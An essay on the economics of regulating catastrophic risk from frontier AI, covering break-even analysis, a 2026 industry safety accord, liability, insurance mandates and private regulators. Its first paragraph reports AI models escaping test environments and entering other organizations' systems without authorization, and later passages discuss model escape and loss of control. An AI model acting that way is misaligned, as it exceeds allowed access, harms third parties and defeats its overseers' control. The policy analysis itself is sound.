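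Competition has not solved that problem so far. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that Anthropic has reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organizations' systems without authorization, and that OpenAI and Meta have disclosed similar incidents. These incidents are good evidence that developers cannot reliably contain their models, but weaker evidence about catastrophes, since none came close to one.

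Public concern cannot replace this evidence, because people can worry about a market that works well. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The poll shows political demand for action but does not establish a market failure.

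### Jones's estimates of justified spending

The economist Charles Jones bases his estimate in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) on the value of a statistical life, which agencies use to put a dollar figure on small reductions in the risk of death. A typical value is $10 million, meaning that people would pay about $1,000 each to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. If the danger is spread over ten to twenty years, that justifies spending roughly 5 to 10 percent of income a year, provided the spending eliminates the risk.

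Jones then uses a model in which spending removes only part of the risk and each extra dollar does less than the one before. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best amount to spend is at least 1 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) a year, and under some it is more than 10 percent. It can be zero if spending does little to reduce the risk. He reaches the large figures without counting future generations. He points out that the United States in effect gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 percent.

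One percent of US GDP is more than $300 billion a year. Known charitable grants for AI safety come to hundreds of millions of dollars. Developers don't publish their own safety spending, but it would have to be several hundred times larger than the grants for the total to reach one percent of GDP.

If the risk is anywhere near 1 percent and money can reduce it, Jones's estimates are strong evidence that the problem is significant, but they do not show that a market failure causes it. Jones asks what society as a whole should spend, so the shortfall could lie with governments as easily as with developers. His figures also do not show that researchers could use $300 billion well next year.

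An agency also could not cite the 1 percent as a finding, because Jones assumes it. The median respondent in Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something similarly bad and permanent. But the respondents disagreed widely, and nobody has a record of how well AI researchers predict such things.

### Break-even analysis

An agency that cannot estimate the probability of a catastrophe can still calculate how much a rule would have to reduce that probability to justify its cost. The Department of Homeland Security has done this for rules against terrorism because it cannot predict attacks. If a rule costs C a year and a catastrophe would cost H, the rule breaks even when it lowers the annual chance of a catastrophe by C divided by H.

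The table applies this to a rule that costs $1 billion a year, including safety spending, delay and paperwork. The last two rows use a value of $10 million per life and leave out other losses.

| Catastrophe | Loss | Reduction in annual chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Large industrial disaster | $20 billion | 1 in 20 |
| The numerical example | $200 billion | 1 in 200 |
| Ten times larger | $2 trillion | 1 in 2,000 |
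| Deaths of 10 million Americans | $100 trillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Deaths of all 340 million Americans | $3,400 trillion | 1 in 3.4 million |

Officials can then ask whether the required reduction is believable. Suppose developers release four models a year like the one in the numerical example, each with a 1 in 200 chance of causing a $200 billion catastrophe, so that the annual risk is about 2 percent. A rule that halved that risk would prevent about $2 billion of expected harm a year, twice its cost. If the annual risk were only 0.1 percent, the same rule could not break even, because the required reduction would be larger than the whole risk.

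*Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022, Institute for Law and AI) argues that policymakers cannot avoid acting on probabilities, which answers the objection that AI is too uncertain for any numbers. People who say they cannot estimate the chance of an attack on the New York subway still ride it, so they must think the chance is very small. Similarly, an agency that rejects a rule because of its cost acts as if the rule would reduce the risk by less than the break-even amount, and it should be willing to defend that belief.

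The last two rows show a weakness in the method. If the imagined loss is large enough, almost any rule passes, even a useless one that someone claims has a one in a million chance of helping. An opponent could use the same arithmetic against a rule by arguing that delaying AI might delay a cure for a future plague. Phillips-Robins therefore warns against relying only on multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous losses, and wants agencies to give careful qualitative reasons as well. For an AI rule, that would mean explaining step by step how a model could cause the catastrophe and which step the rule would block.

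### Counting only US residents

The 2003 Circular focuses on effects on US citizens and residents and counts effects abroad separately. This can change how large the market failure appears, or whether it appears at all.

Suppose the $200 billion loss in the numerical example were spread around the world. If it were spread in proportion to income, the United States would bear about a quarter, or $50 billion. Raising safety spending from $50 million to $150 million would then prevent $125 million of expected harm to Americans, for a net gain of $25 million instead of $400 million. If it were spread in proportion to population, the United States would bear about 4 percent, or $8 billion. Even the first $50 million of safety spending would then prevent only $40 million of expected harm to Americans, and the agency would conclude that developers should spend nothing.

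The agency can include foreign harm that returns to the United States, such as an epidemic that crosses the border or the loss of export markets. The restriction also matters much less for the largest catastrophes. The break-even table shows that the deaths of all Americans would be enough to justify a costly rule, even if the agency counted no one else. The restriction matters most for mid-sized disasters, where insurance and lawsuits are also most likely to work.

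### The baseline in December 2026

An agency should credit a federal rule only with the precautions it adds to the baseline. By December 2026 the baseline included developers' own safety frameworks, ordinary tort law, California's disclosure law and the New York law that takes effect in January. It also included an executive order and an accord with six companies, both of which President Trump signed on September 29.

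Trump's executive order does very little about safety. It tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and gives the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*.

The accord matters more. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, agreed to four layers of control over their most advanced models:

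- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who does the same;
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

On December 3, task force leaders and company executives agreed on deadlines for these goals, but the agreement is "nonbinding", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors is December 31, and the companies set January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

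It is too early to say how much the accord adds. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) notes that the companies already did some of what it asks, or had promised to. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no penalties. Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models, have not signed it. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center told Rugaber and colleagues that reducing the risk would take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race. The accord contains none of these, so a developer that had a financial reason to take too little care before September still has that reason.

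Even so, a voluntary promise can have legal consequences, because a developer that ignored its auditor might have to explain why under oath. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects more congressional oversight next year and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that those commitments match what they tell Congress and regulators.

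Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), added another voluntary program in June. The order directs agencies to design a framework under which developers may give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners. The National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities. *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) reports that many details of the government's process remain confidential. An outside economist would therefore have trouble including the program in a baseline.

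The choice of baseline can determine the result. In the numerical example, one developer spends $50 million on safety. A rule requiring $150 million is worth $400 million per model if the accord does not change that spending, but adds only paperwork if the accord already raises it to $150 million. An agency that thought the two equally likely would credit the rule with $200 million per model, less the cost of the paperwork. OMB allows agencies to present more than one baseline when the choice matters this much. The first auditors' reports would be much better evidence than either assumption, if officials could see them.

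### Why the rule should be federal

Courts can deal with some of the harm, but they cannot collect from a bankrupt company or compensate the victims of a disaster that leaves no working courts. Antitrust enforcement is a poor alternative because it addresses market power rather than harm to outsiders. It could stop two developers from merging, but it would not make either pay for the harm it causes, and it might block an agreement between them to slow development.

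State law is a more serious alternative. A state that sets rules for its own residents' benefit will tend to require too little safety spending, because most of the protection goes to people elsewhere. Suppose the $200 billion loss would fall entirely on Americans, in proportion to population. California's share would be about $23 billion, which is enough to justify requiring $50 million of safety spending. But requiring $150 million would be worthwhile for a state's own residents only if they bore at least 20 percent of the loss, or $40 billion, and no state has that large a share of the population. Legislators may also care about people in other states, though, and California and New York have acted without waiting for Congress.

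The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research organization that generally favors light regulation, makes a different argument for national rules. In comments to the White House science office, it points out that developers can't practically train a different model for each state, so one state's strict law can become the national standard. ICLE wants Congress to override state laws on how companies design, develop and train AI models. Its argument supports a single set of rules, but a federal law that removed state protections without replacing them would make the market failure worse.

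### When government makes things worse

The Competitive Enterprise Institute (CEI), a free-market advocacy group, rejects the starting point of this analysis. CEI's *The Regulatory Plan needs a regulatory plan* calls OMB's approach an outdated "market failure" model that presumes regulation is legitimate once someone finds a defect in a market. CEI considers political failure the deeper problem, because government action can concentrate benefits on a few people, spread costs over many and create bad incentives. It proposes a congressional Office of Political Failure Analysis. CEI is writing about regulation in general, but its criticism also applies to AI. Safety auditors and established developers could gain a lot from a rule whose costs fell on millions of users.

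CEI also complains that OMB's latest report on the benefits and costs of federal rules is an incomplete draft for fiscal year 2023. If the government rarely checks whether its rules work, a bad AI rule could last a long time.

Nuclear power shows how a safety rule can lock in the wrong technology. Researchers in the 1950s were studying dozens of reactor types. By 1962, according to Bryan and Teodoridis, the Atomic Energy Commission was accepting applications only for "proven reactor concepts". The industry settled on light water reactors, which even then did not look like the most efficient or the safest design. An AI regulator that required today's testing and training methods could likewise shut out better methods that nobody has developed yet.

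How much this should worry an agency depends on the kind of mistake. Suppose a rule makes the developer in the numerical example spend $100 million more. Society gains $400 million if the precautions work and loses $100 million if they do nothing, so the rule is worthwhile unless the chance of failure is above 80 percent. But if a failed rule locks in a worse method and doubles the chance of catastrophe to 1 in 100, society loses $1.1 billion, and the rule is worthwhile only if the chance of failure is below about 27 percent. Agencies should therefore be much more wary of rules that prescribe a method than of rules that might only waste money.

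Political failure can also cause too little regulation, which is the best reply to CEI. The costs of an AI safety rule would fall on a few rich companies, while the benefits would be spread over everyone who might otherwise have died. By CEI's own logic, the companies would have more influence than the beneficiaries. According to The Straits Times, people who run or invest in AI companies were among the biggest individual donors in 2025 to MAGA Inc., a committee that supports the president. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and his wife gave it $25 million. Donations do not prove that anyone bought a policy, but an Office of Political Failure Analysis would have to examine decisions not to regulate as closely as decisions to regulate.

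### Waiting for information

ICLE accepts that regulators should correct market failures with tools that match the failure, but it wants them to wait, an approach it calls "strategic forbearance". It argues mainly from option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until better information arrives. Meanwhile, ICLE would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, and use waivers and pilot programs to learn what goes wrong.

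An extended version of the numerical example shows when waiting is worthwhile. Suppose developers will release eleven models, and an agency thinks there is a 50 percent chance that spending an extra $100 million on precautions for each model would prevent $500 million of expected harm per model, and a 50 percent chance that it would prevent none. After the first model, everyone learns which is true.

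| Policy | Expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Require the precautions now and never repeal the rule | $1,650 million |
| Wait for one model, then decide | $2,000 million |
| Require them now and repeal the rule if they prove useless | $2,150 million |

A rule that the agency can repeal is better than waiting, which is better than a permanent rule. ICLE recommends that AI rules expire unless the government renews them, and a reliable expiry date would answer much of ICLE's own objection. Waiting also has value only if it brings new information. If nobody ever learned whether the precautions worked, the permanent rule would still be worth $1,650 million and waiting would be worth nothing. Regulators can learn about compliance costs and ordinary failures from early releases, but they will learn much less about rare catastrophes, and an early release could itself cause a catastrophe.

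ICLE's main precedent is commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless there was a serious incident. Companies had to tell passengers about the risks and get their written consent. ICLE credits this policy with helping the industry grow, and thinks the agency can now write safety standards based on experience. But Congress has extended the restriction several times, most recently to 2028, which shows that a temporary restriction can last for decades.

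The precedent also fits catastrophic risk badly. Congress let people accept risks to themselves, but, as ICLE notes, the agency kept its power to license launches and protect the general public, including people on the ground who had not agreed to any risk. Most potential victims of an AI catastrophe have not agreed to the risk either.

Bryan and Teodoridis also prefer liability to advance restrictions when a technology's future is uncertain, but they make an exception for harms that are specific, foreseeable and preventable. That exception probably covers a model helping someone make a known pathogen, but it may not cover a model escaping in an unexpected way, since regulators would not know what to restrict.

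### The cost of doing nothing

In *Catastrophic Risk Review* (2022), another essay from the Institute for Law and AI, law professor Michael Livermore argues that the regulatory review system favors inaction. Agencies choose what to work on for legal and political reasons, and OIRA reviews the rules they propose, so nobody analyzes the costs and benefits of a rule that no agency proposed. He argues that this matters less for car safety or air pollution, where established agencies have clear duties. For catastrophic risks, including those from advanced AI, he thinks failing to act is a far more likely cause of harm than acting badly.

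There are good reasons to expect neglect. Phillips-Robins notes that people tend to ignore small probabilities and dangers they have never experienced, and that voters rarely reward politicians for preventing a disaster decades away. The regulatory budget makes neglect more likely because Executive Order 14192 counts the cost of a new rule but not the cost of going without it.

Livermore wants OIRA to lead a regular review of catastrophic risks and to look for measures whose benefits justify their costs. The review could recommend research funding or new laws as well as rules. OIRA set a precedent under George W. Bush by sending agencies "prompt letters" that urged them to consider particular actions. A 2001 letter asked the Food and Drug Administration to finish a rule on labeling trans fats, which it did in 2003.

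Livermore and CEI could both be right, because the government could write too many minor rules and still neglect the largest dangers. But Livermore's argument shows only that someone should do the analysis. He asserts that worthwhile steps against AI risk were already available in 2022, but an agency would still have to show that a particular rule was one of them. The agency might also find that it had no legal power to act, in which case the review could lead only to a recommendation to Congress.

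### Reasons other than market failure

An agency can sometimes justify a rule without naming a market failure. The simplest case is when a statute requires the rule, although the agency must usually still compare its options.

National security is another way to justify federal action. Order 12866 exempts many rules about military and foreign affairs from review, though not those on imports and exports of non-defense goods. The June order on AI relies on national security throughout and does not mention a market failure. It states that its section on frontier models does not authorize compulsory licensing. Under this approach, the government tests models because it needs to know what they can do, whether or not developers have the right incentives. The drawback is that classified tests give insurers, courts and the public no information to act on.

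Governments also act against crime without an economic analysis of why people commit it. The June order tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. Crime control can also include rules for suppliers. A 2002 law requires US laboratories that hold the most dangerous pathogens to register with the government and let it screen their staff. Congress passed the law to keep the pathogens away from terrorists and did not need to identify a market failure first.

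Executive Order 12866 also lets agencies act on failures of public institutions. For frontier AI, these could include an agency without enough experts to test a model, officials who don't share warnings with one another, or unclear antitrust rules that keep developers from discussing safety. The remedy is usually to fix the institution, since licensing developers, for example, would not give an agency the experts it lacks.

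### Misuse and loss of control

Deliberate misuse fits the security and crime justifications for regulation well. If a terrorist group uses a model to make a pathogen, no market failure explains why it wants to kill people. Punishment will not deter attackers who are willing to die, so the government has good reason to make attacks harder in advance, as it does by restricting access to pathogens. It could require developers to block dangerous requests and protect their models from theft.

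These routes show that the government should care about the attack, but they do not explain why developers would block too few dangerous requests without a rule. An agency needs that explanation to estimate how much the rule would add. The most likely reason is that the victims would be outsiders, which makes the harm an externality. The agency could reasonably cite security to show the need for a rule and externality to explain why developers would block too few requests without one.

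Loss of control does not fit well under crime as a reason to regulate. Federal hacking law mainly punishes intentional break-ins, but a developer whose model escapes from a test may have been careless without intending any crime, and the model itself cannot be prosecuted. Such an escape is more like a chemical plant explosion that injures the neighbors, which economists would treat as an ordinary externality. National security could still be a reason to act if the model might attack power grids or military systems, but an agency that cited it for every AI accident would be relying on a very broad definition of security.

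The exception is a model that the government operates. If the military lost control of one, market failure could not explain the mistake, because the operator was not trying to make a profit. Liability and insurance would do little to make the military more careful. Its safeguards would have to come from Congress, the president or the military's own rules.

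## Choosing instruments when several failures are present

Developers probably face several market failures at once. A company might pay for only part of the harm it causes, fear a rival's launch, and misjudge its own model. A remedy that would fix one of these problems on its own may do nothing while the others remain.

### Counting targets and instruments

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen worked out how many policy tools a government needs. Economists usually start from taxes and spending and predict employment or prices. In *Interdependence and Consistency of Economic Policies*, Tinbergen (1952) instead started from the employment and prices a government wants and solved for the policies that would produce them.

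A government generally needs at least as many independent instruments as it has targets, because each target adds an equation and each instrument adds an unknown. If it has more instruments than targets, several combinations will work and it can choose the cheapest. Instruments are independent only if they work in different ways. Liability and required insurance both raise a developer's exposure, so a law that relied on both for that effect would still lack a tool against races.

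Under Tinbergen's rule, the number of instruments an agency needs depends on how many targets it has, not on how many market failures are present. If its only target is $150 million of safety spending, a safety floor could be enough, whether developers spend too little for one reason or several. If the agency also wants new safety methods and compensation for victims, it has two more targets that the floor does not meet.

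One instrument can still affect several targets. Stronger liability may make developers more careful but also discourage them from looking for dangers, so an agency would need to design its liability and reporting rules together.

### How fixing one defect can make things worse

In *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956), Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed that when a government cannot correct one defect in an economy, correcting another may leave people worse off. In *Reflections on the general theory of second best at its golden jubilee*, Lipsey (2007) gives the example of a small country that makes one good and imports two others. If the country has to keep its tariff on one import, the best tariff on the other could be higher, lower or even negative, depending on which goods people use together and which they use as substitutes.

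Market power and harm to outsiders can interact in the same way. Suppose a dominant AI developer limits its releases to keep prices high, and competition would bring one more model to market. That model is worth $800 million to its users and maker before safety spending. If the developer spends $50 million on safety, the model causes $1 billion of expected harm and leaves society $250 million worse off. If it spends $150 million, the expected harm falls to $500 million and society gains $150 million. Promoting competition therefore helps only if developers already take enough care.

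Economists disagree about how much this theory should affect policy. Otto Davis and Andrew Whinston pointed out in 1965 that it does not apply when two parts of an economy have no effect on each other. Lipsey replies that he knows of few demonstrated cases of such independence. Frontier AI is unlikely to be one, because harm that developers do not pay for and races between developers both affect how much a developer decides to spend before a launch.

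Yew-Kwang Ng has argued that correcting defects one at a time is the best policy under quite general conditions. Lipsey (2012) disputes this in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory*, a Cato Journal article, calls second-best theory suitable for blackboard demonstrations but incapable of advancing the analysis of public issues.

Lipsey does not think a government could calculate the ideal policy for a whole economy. He recommends improvements suited to a particular situation, using theory, evidence and a good deal of judgment. An agency can follow that advice by asking how developers would respond to each remedy if the other market failures remained.

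### The example with two failures

Suppose the two developers in the earlier example face both limited exposure and a race. With $20 billion of exposure, they spend $50 million even if they can make a binding agreement, because each has a total cost of $200 million if both are careful and $150 million if neither is. Full liability makes them want an agreement, but without one each still gains by launching early. Correcting either problem alone achieves nothing, but correcting both saves society $400 million per model. An agency that evaluated the two remedies only separately would wrongly reject both, so agencies should also evaluate them as a package.

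Even without an agreement, liability could give a developer in the race enough reason to take greater care, but the developer would have to expect to pay more than $280 billion in damages for the $200 billion catastrophe. Greater care would then reduce its expected payment by more than $700 million, enough to cover $100 million of precautions and $600 million of lost sales. Few companies, if any, could pay $280 billion.

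A spending floor that binds both developers works whichever defect is present, so officials can set it without knowing why developers spend too little, though they need to know roughly how much spending is right. If they mistakenly set the floor at $400 million, the cost to society is $800 million per model, compared with $650 million under a correct floor and $1,050 million with no rule.

Some of these results depend on the invented figures. An agreement alone would be enough if each developer had more than $40 billion of exposure, and full liability alone would be enough if a late launch cost less than $400 million in sales. The $400 million floor is better than no rule only if the catastrophe would cost more than about $117 billion.

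A floor that developers obey can raise what they spend on precautions, whatever was keeping that spending low. To set the floor at a sensible level, officials need some idea of what the precautions achieve.

### Using liability and regulation together

*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) explains why a government might want both a standard and liability. In the model, each company knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how that harm varies across companies. A uniform standard is therefore too strict for the safer companies and too lenient for the more dangerous ones.

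Liability lets each company use its own knowledge to decide how much care to take. If spending *x* on care makes the chance of an accident *p(x)*, the best level of care for society minimizes *x* + *p(x)h*, where *h* is the harm. But the company minimizes *x* + *p(x)q* min(*h*, *y*), where *q* is the chance of a lawsuit after an accident and *y* is the company's assets. It therefore takes too little care if *q* is below 1 or *y* is less than *h*.

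When a government uses both a safety standard and liability, it can set a lower standard than it would need without liability, because the more dangerous companies will choose to do more than the standard requires. In Shavell's numerical example, potential harm ranges from $10,000 to $100,000, and the best standard without liability is $86.12 of care. The table shows the best standard when companies are also liable.

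| Assets of each company | Chance of a lawsuit | Best standard | Companies whose care the standard raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $70 | Those that could cause less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | $76 | Those that could cause less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | $86.12 | All of them |

In the last case, liability is too weak to add anything to the standard. Catastrophic risk from frontier AI is probably closest to that case. For smaller, more traceable harms, liability would still lead many developers to do more than a modest standard required.

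Shavell also considers a regulator that knows something about the danger that companies don't. In a version of the first case, companies expect a hidden part of the harm to be $10,000. The best standard is still $70 if they are right, but it rises to $81 if the regulator knows the true figure is $20,000. If the true figure is zero, liability alone produces enough care and no standard is needed. Similarly, classified intelligence about terrorists' interest in AI could justify a stricter floor if officials could not share it with developers.

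In Shavell's model, companies must meet the standard before they can operate. If developers can break the rule, liability becomes useful again because it reduces the gain from breaking it. In the two-developer example, a developer that pays for all the harm it causes gains $200 million by ignoring a $150 million floor while its rival obeys. If its exposure is only $20 billion, it gains $650 million, so the fine needed to deter it is more than three times as large. A small developer might be unable to pay such a fine, so the regulator would need the power to block its launch.

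### Which instruments fit which diagnosis

The table shows how well each of the main instruments fits the four diagnoses. An instrument is a direct fit if it acts on the cause of the failure, a partial fit if it helps only under further conditions, and a mismatch if it leaves the main problem in place.

| Instrument | Harm to outsiders | Poor information | Underfunded research | Competitive races |
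|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liability and required insurance | **Direct:** the developer pays, up to its exposure | **Partial:** lawsuits and underwriting uncover facts, but developers may avoid looking for dangers | **Partial:** developers want better methods, but rivals can still copy them | **Partial:** damages may have to exceed the harm |
| Risk tax | **Direct:** the developer pays before any harm occurs | **Mismatch:** officials need the missing risk estimate to set the tax | **Partial:** developers want better methods, but rivals can still copy them | **Partial:** the tax may have to exceed the expected harm |
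| Disclosure, audits and incident reports | **Partial:** insurers and courts can use the facts, but outsiders still bear the loss | **Direct:** known facts reach people who can act on them | **Mismatch:** reports can show what is missing but do not pay for it | **Partial:** rivals can check promises, but may also learn that the race is close |
| Public research funding | **Partial:** care becomes cheaper, but developers may still not take it | **Partial:** research can produce new tests, but not make developers share results | **Direct:** the government pays for what everyone can use | **Mismatch:** an early launch still wins customers |
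| Safety floor | **Partial:** developers take more care, but victims still bear the remaining harm | **Mismatch:** officials need the missing knowledge to set the floor | **Mismatch:** developers can comply with existing methods | **Direct:** no developer can gain by taking less care |
| License | **Partial:** officials can stop a dangerous release, but approved models can still cause unpaid harm | **Partial:** developers have to show evidence first, but it may not exist | **Mismatch:** approval does not fund new methods | **Partial:** officials can stop a rushed launch, but may protect established companies |
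| Launch delay or antitrust relief | **Mismatch:** developers can wait without taking more care | **Partial:** developers have time for tests but may not run them | **Mismatch:** developers can still wait for others to do the research | **Partial:** it works if developers would be careful without the race |

Required insurance is a direct fit for harm to outsiders only if the coverage is large enough to affect the developer's decisions. A floor can also raise spending when the main problem is harm the developer doesn't pay for, as the combined example shows, but it is a partial fit because a developer that meets it still has no reason to prevent the remaining harm.

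### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

An agency that sees only the race between developers might give them antitrust relief. If developers also face too little liability, they will use that relief to agree on $50 million of safety spending, and they might discuss prices in the same meetings. If the agency instead considers only the harm that developers don't pay for, it might spend years strengthening liability and find that they still rush.

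A minimum safety standard protects against misidentifying the market failure because it does not depend on which failure is present, but it makes setting the wrong level of care more harmful. Liability lets developers work out how much care is worthwhile, but it fails if the agency has overlooked a race between them.

The agency may also see a failure where none exists. Suppose developers already spend $150 million, and a floor at that level would add $20 million of paperwork per model. If developers are actually spending only $50 million and the agency does nothing, society loses $400 million per model. The floor is worthwhile if the chance that they are spending only $50 million is more than 5 percent.

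The calculation changes if officials would set the floor too high. Ignoring paperwork costs, a $400 million floor saves $250 million per model if developers now spend $50 million, but wastes $150 million if they already spend $150 million. The floor is worthwhile only if the chance that developers are spending too little exceeds 37.5 percent. An agency that understands the precautions well can therefore act on weaker evidence of a market failure.

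### Reporting before standards

A common proposal is to require reports first and set standards later. Reports cost less than most standards, and officials can learn from them which precautions work. Insurers and auditors could use the reports too. California's incident reports and the auditors that developers have agreed to hire may already supply some of this information.

Waiting also has a cost. Suppose developers release four models a year and spend $50 million on each. An agency acting now would set a rough floor of $400 million. If it instead collects reports for a year, society loses the $1 billion that the rough floor would have saved. If the reports then let the agency choose a floor of $150 million, society gains $600 million a year compared with the rough floor and recovers the loss in about twenty months.

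But if the agency can correct a minimum standard later, it should impose a rough one and collect reports at the same time. Reporting first makes more sense when officials know too little to set even a rough standard, or when a bad one would be hard to remove.

The order of the other tools also matters. Raising developers' exposure should come before antitrust relief, because otherwise developers would have no reason to agree with each other to take more care. Research funding should start early because a new method may take years to develop. Licensing can wait until officials have a test that separates safe developers from dangerous ones, unless a specific danger is too serious to leave to the other tools.

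### Trout's insurance mandate

Some proposals would use one institution to correct several failures. The narrow insurance mandate that Trout favors would require each frontier developer to buy at least about $2 billion of catastrophe coverage from a highly rated insurer. The policy could not include insurers' usual exclusions, such as those for nuclear harm and critical infrastructure failures.

Developers could not meet the requirement through a pure captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent. Trout thinks a captive would do little about overconfidence, races or neglected research, because it shares the developer's interests. He contrasts his plan with a broad mandate that would cover many AI companies for about $100 million each and allow exclusions. He expects such a mandate to do little, because insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves.

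Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover much more than $500 million per developer. The government would therefore encourage developers to set up a mutual insurer, which they would own together, as US nuclear plant operators did. If the developers failed to agree, the government could force insurance companies to share the risk through a joint underwriting association. Either would probably have a monopoly, which Trout considers an advantage because no competing insurer could copy its safety research.

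The financial incentive in this plan may be too weak. If the premium equals the expected payout on $2 billion of coverage, raising safety spending from $50 million to $150 million saves a developer only $5 million in premiums. Insurers told Trout that they would charge 6 to 10 percent of the policy limit even for much smaller policies. At 10 percent, $2 billion of coverage would cost $200 million. If the insurer halved that price for a model with half the risk, the developer would save $100 million, just enough to pay for the extra safety spending.

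Trout acknowledges that insurers would find it hard to price the technical differences between developers. They might charge by the size of the business instead, which would discourage activity without rewarding care. An insurer could still refuse to cover a developer that lacked certain safeguards. If a monopoly insurer imposed that condition on every competing developer, it would work much like a minimum safety standard.

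But an insurer with $2 billion at stake would reduce its expected payouts by only $5 million if it demanded $100 million of extra precautions. A mutual insurer would have even less reason to do so, since its owners would pay for the precautions. The government would have to set the condition itself or require far more coverage.

The plan also works better alongside strict liability. Under a negligence rule, courts usually judge developers by established practice, so a monopoly insurer could hold down claims by holding every developer to a low standard, and it might oppose research that would raise that standard. Trout takes seriously the objection that relying on insurers could leave the government without its own experts. He replies that insurers can test ideas for later regulation, as they did when they promoted airbags and lobbied to make them compulsory.

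### Private regulators and certifiers

In *Regulatory Markets* (2026), the law professor Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark of Anthropic propose that companies buy regulation from private firms. The government would set the required results and license regulators that can achieve them. Every covered developer would have to hire a licensed regulator but could switch to another. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, while the government checked their results and could suspend or revoke their licenses.

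Their example is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model do something dangerous. A government worried about biological weapons would first announce when it would start licensing testing firms and the deadline for developers to hire one. An expert group would judge the firms by a broad principle, such as whether their tests gave high confidence that the best available attacks could not make the model useful to terrorists. The group could add more precise measures as it learned.

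This plan addresses the government's lack of technical knowledge, and it can counter races between developers because all of them have to take part. Its weakest point is measuring results. A government can count the crashes of self-driving cars that each private regulator oversees, but it cannot wait for enough AI catastrophes to compare the firms that do the testing. It would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise that the plan is meant to supply.

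Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that competition may fail when only two or three companies build a particular kind of AI. They also warn that private regulators might help their customers cheat. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the government did not formally oversee credit rating agencies' ratings, and the Federal Aviation Administration did not oversee Boeing adequately before the 737 MAX crashes. Hadfield and Clark see an advantage in having officials oversee five or ten regulators instead of perhaps a thousand AI companies. This advantage mostly disappears at the frontier because there are so few developers.

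*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball 2025) offers a rival proposal in which private oversight is voluntary. Developers could seek certification from private bodies that the government authorizes, and certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. Ball proposes certifying whole companies because developers update individual models too often for models to be a good basis for regulation.

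Suppose misuse is the only danger in the numerical example and the certifier requires $150 million of precautions. Without certification, a developer with $20 billion of exposure expects to pay $150 million, made up of $50 million for safety and $100 million in damages. Certification would cost it the same, so it would be indifferent to joining. A developer with more exposure would join, but one with little or none would stay out, even though it has the weakest reason to be careful. A race could also keep other developers out if meeting the requirements delayed their launches.

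The protection also gives up some of the benefits of using liability and regulation together. Shavell notes that under general legal principles, obeying a regulation does not protect a company from lawsuits. Ball's trade would be worthwhile if certification achieved more than the lawsuits it replaced, but harmful if certifiers competed by requiring less of companies, a danger Ball recognizes and tries to guard against.

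### Whether packages cost too much

Economists traditionally held that a single tax or permit system should deal with each pollution problem. *Using a Policy Mix for Pollution Control* (Lehmann, 2008) reviews research that supports combining policies when several market failures reinforce one another. For example, companies may develop too few clean technologies because rivals can copy them, which makes pollution more expensive to reduce. At least one policy for each failure may be justified, but only if its benefits exceed the cost of running it. Lehmann also reports the fear that a policy mix may turn into a "policy mess".

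Political limits can also justify combining instruments. Bennear and Stavins (2007), in *Second-best theory and the use of multiple policy instruments*, find that using several instruments can be the best choice when a government cannot correct every market failure or faces constraints it cannot remove. An agency without the power to tax AI risk might therefore combine reporting with a floor. Bennear and Stavins caution that this finding does not justify every combination governments use.

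The objection to packages is strongest when one tool already achieves what another is meant to do. If audits, reports, insurance and a license each cost a developer $30 million per model, the package costs $120 million, which is less than the $400 million society gains from better care. But if audits and reports alone could enforce an existing floor and secure the whole gain, the insurance and the license would waste $60 million unless they served another purpose, such as compensating victims.

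Sharing the paperwork could reduce the cost. One audit could serve the regulator, the insurer and the board committee that oversees safety. Hadfield and Clark suggest that several countries could license the same private regulator, so that a developer would not have to go through a separate process in each. The saving would be smaller if every country added its own requirements, which their plan allows.
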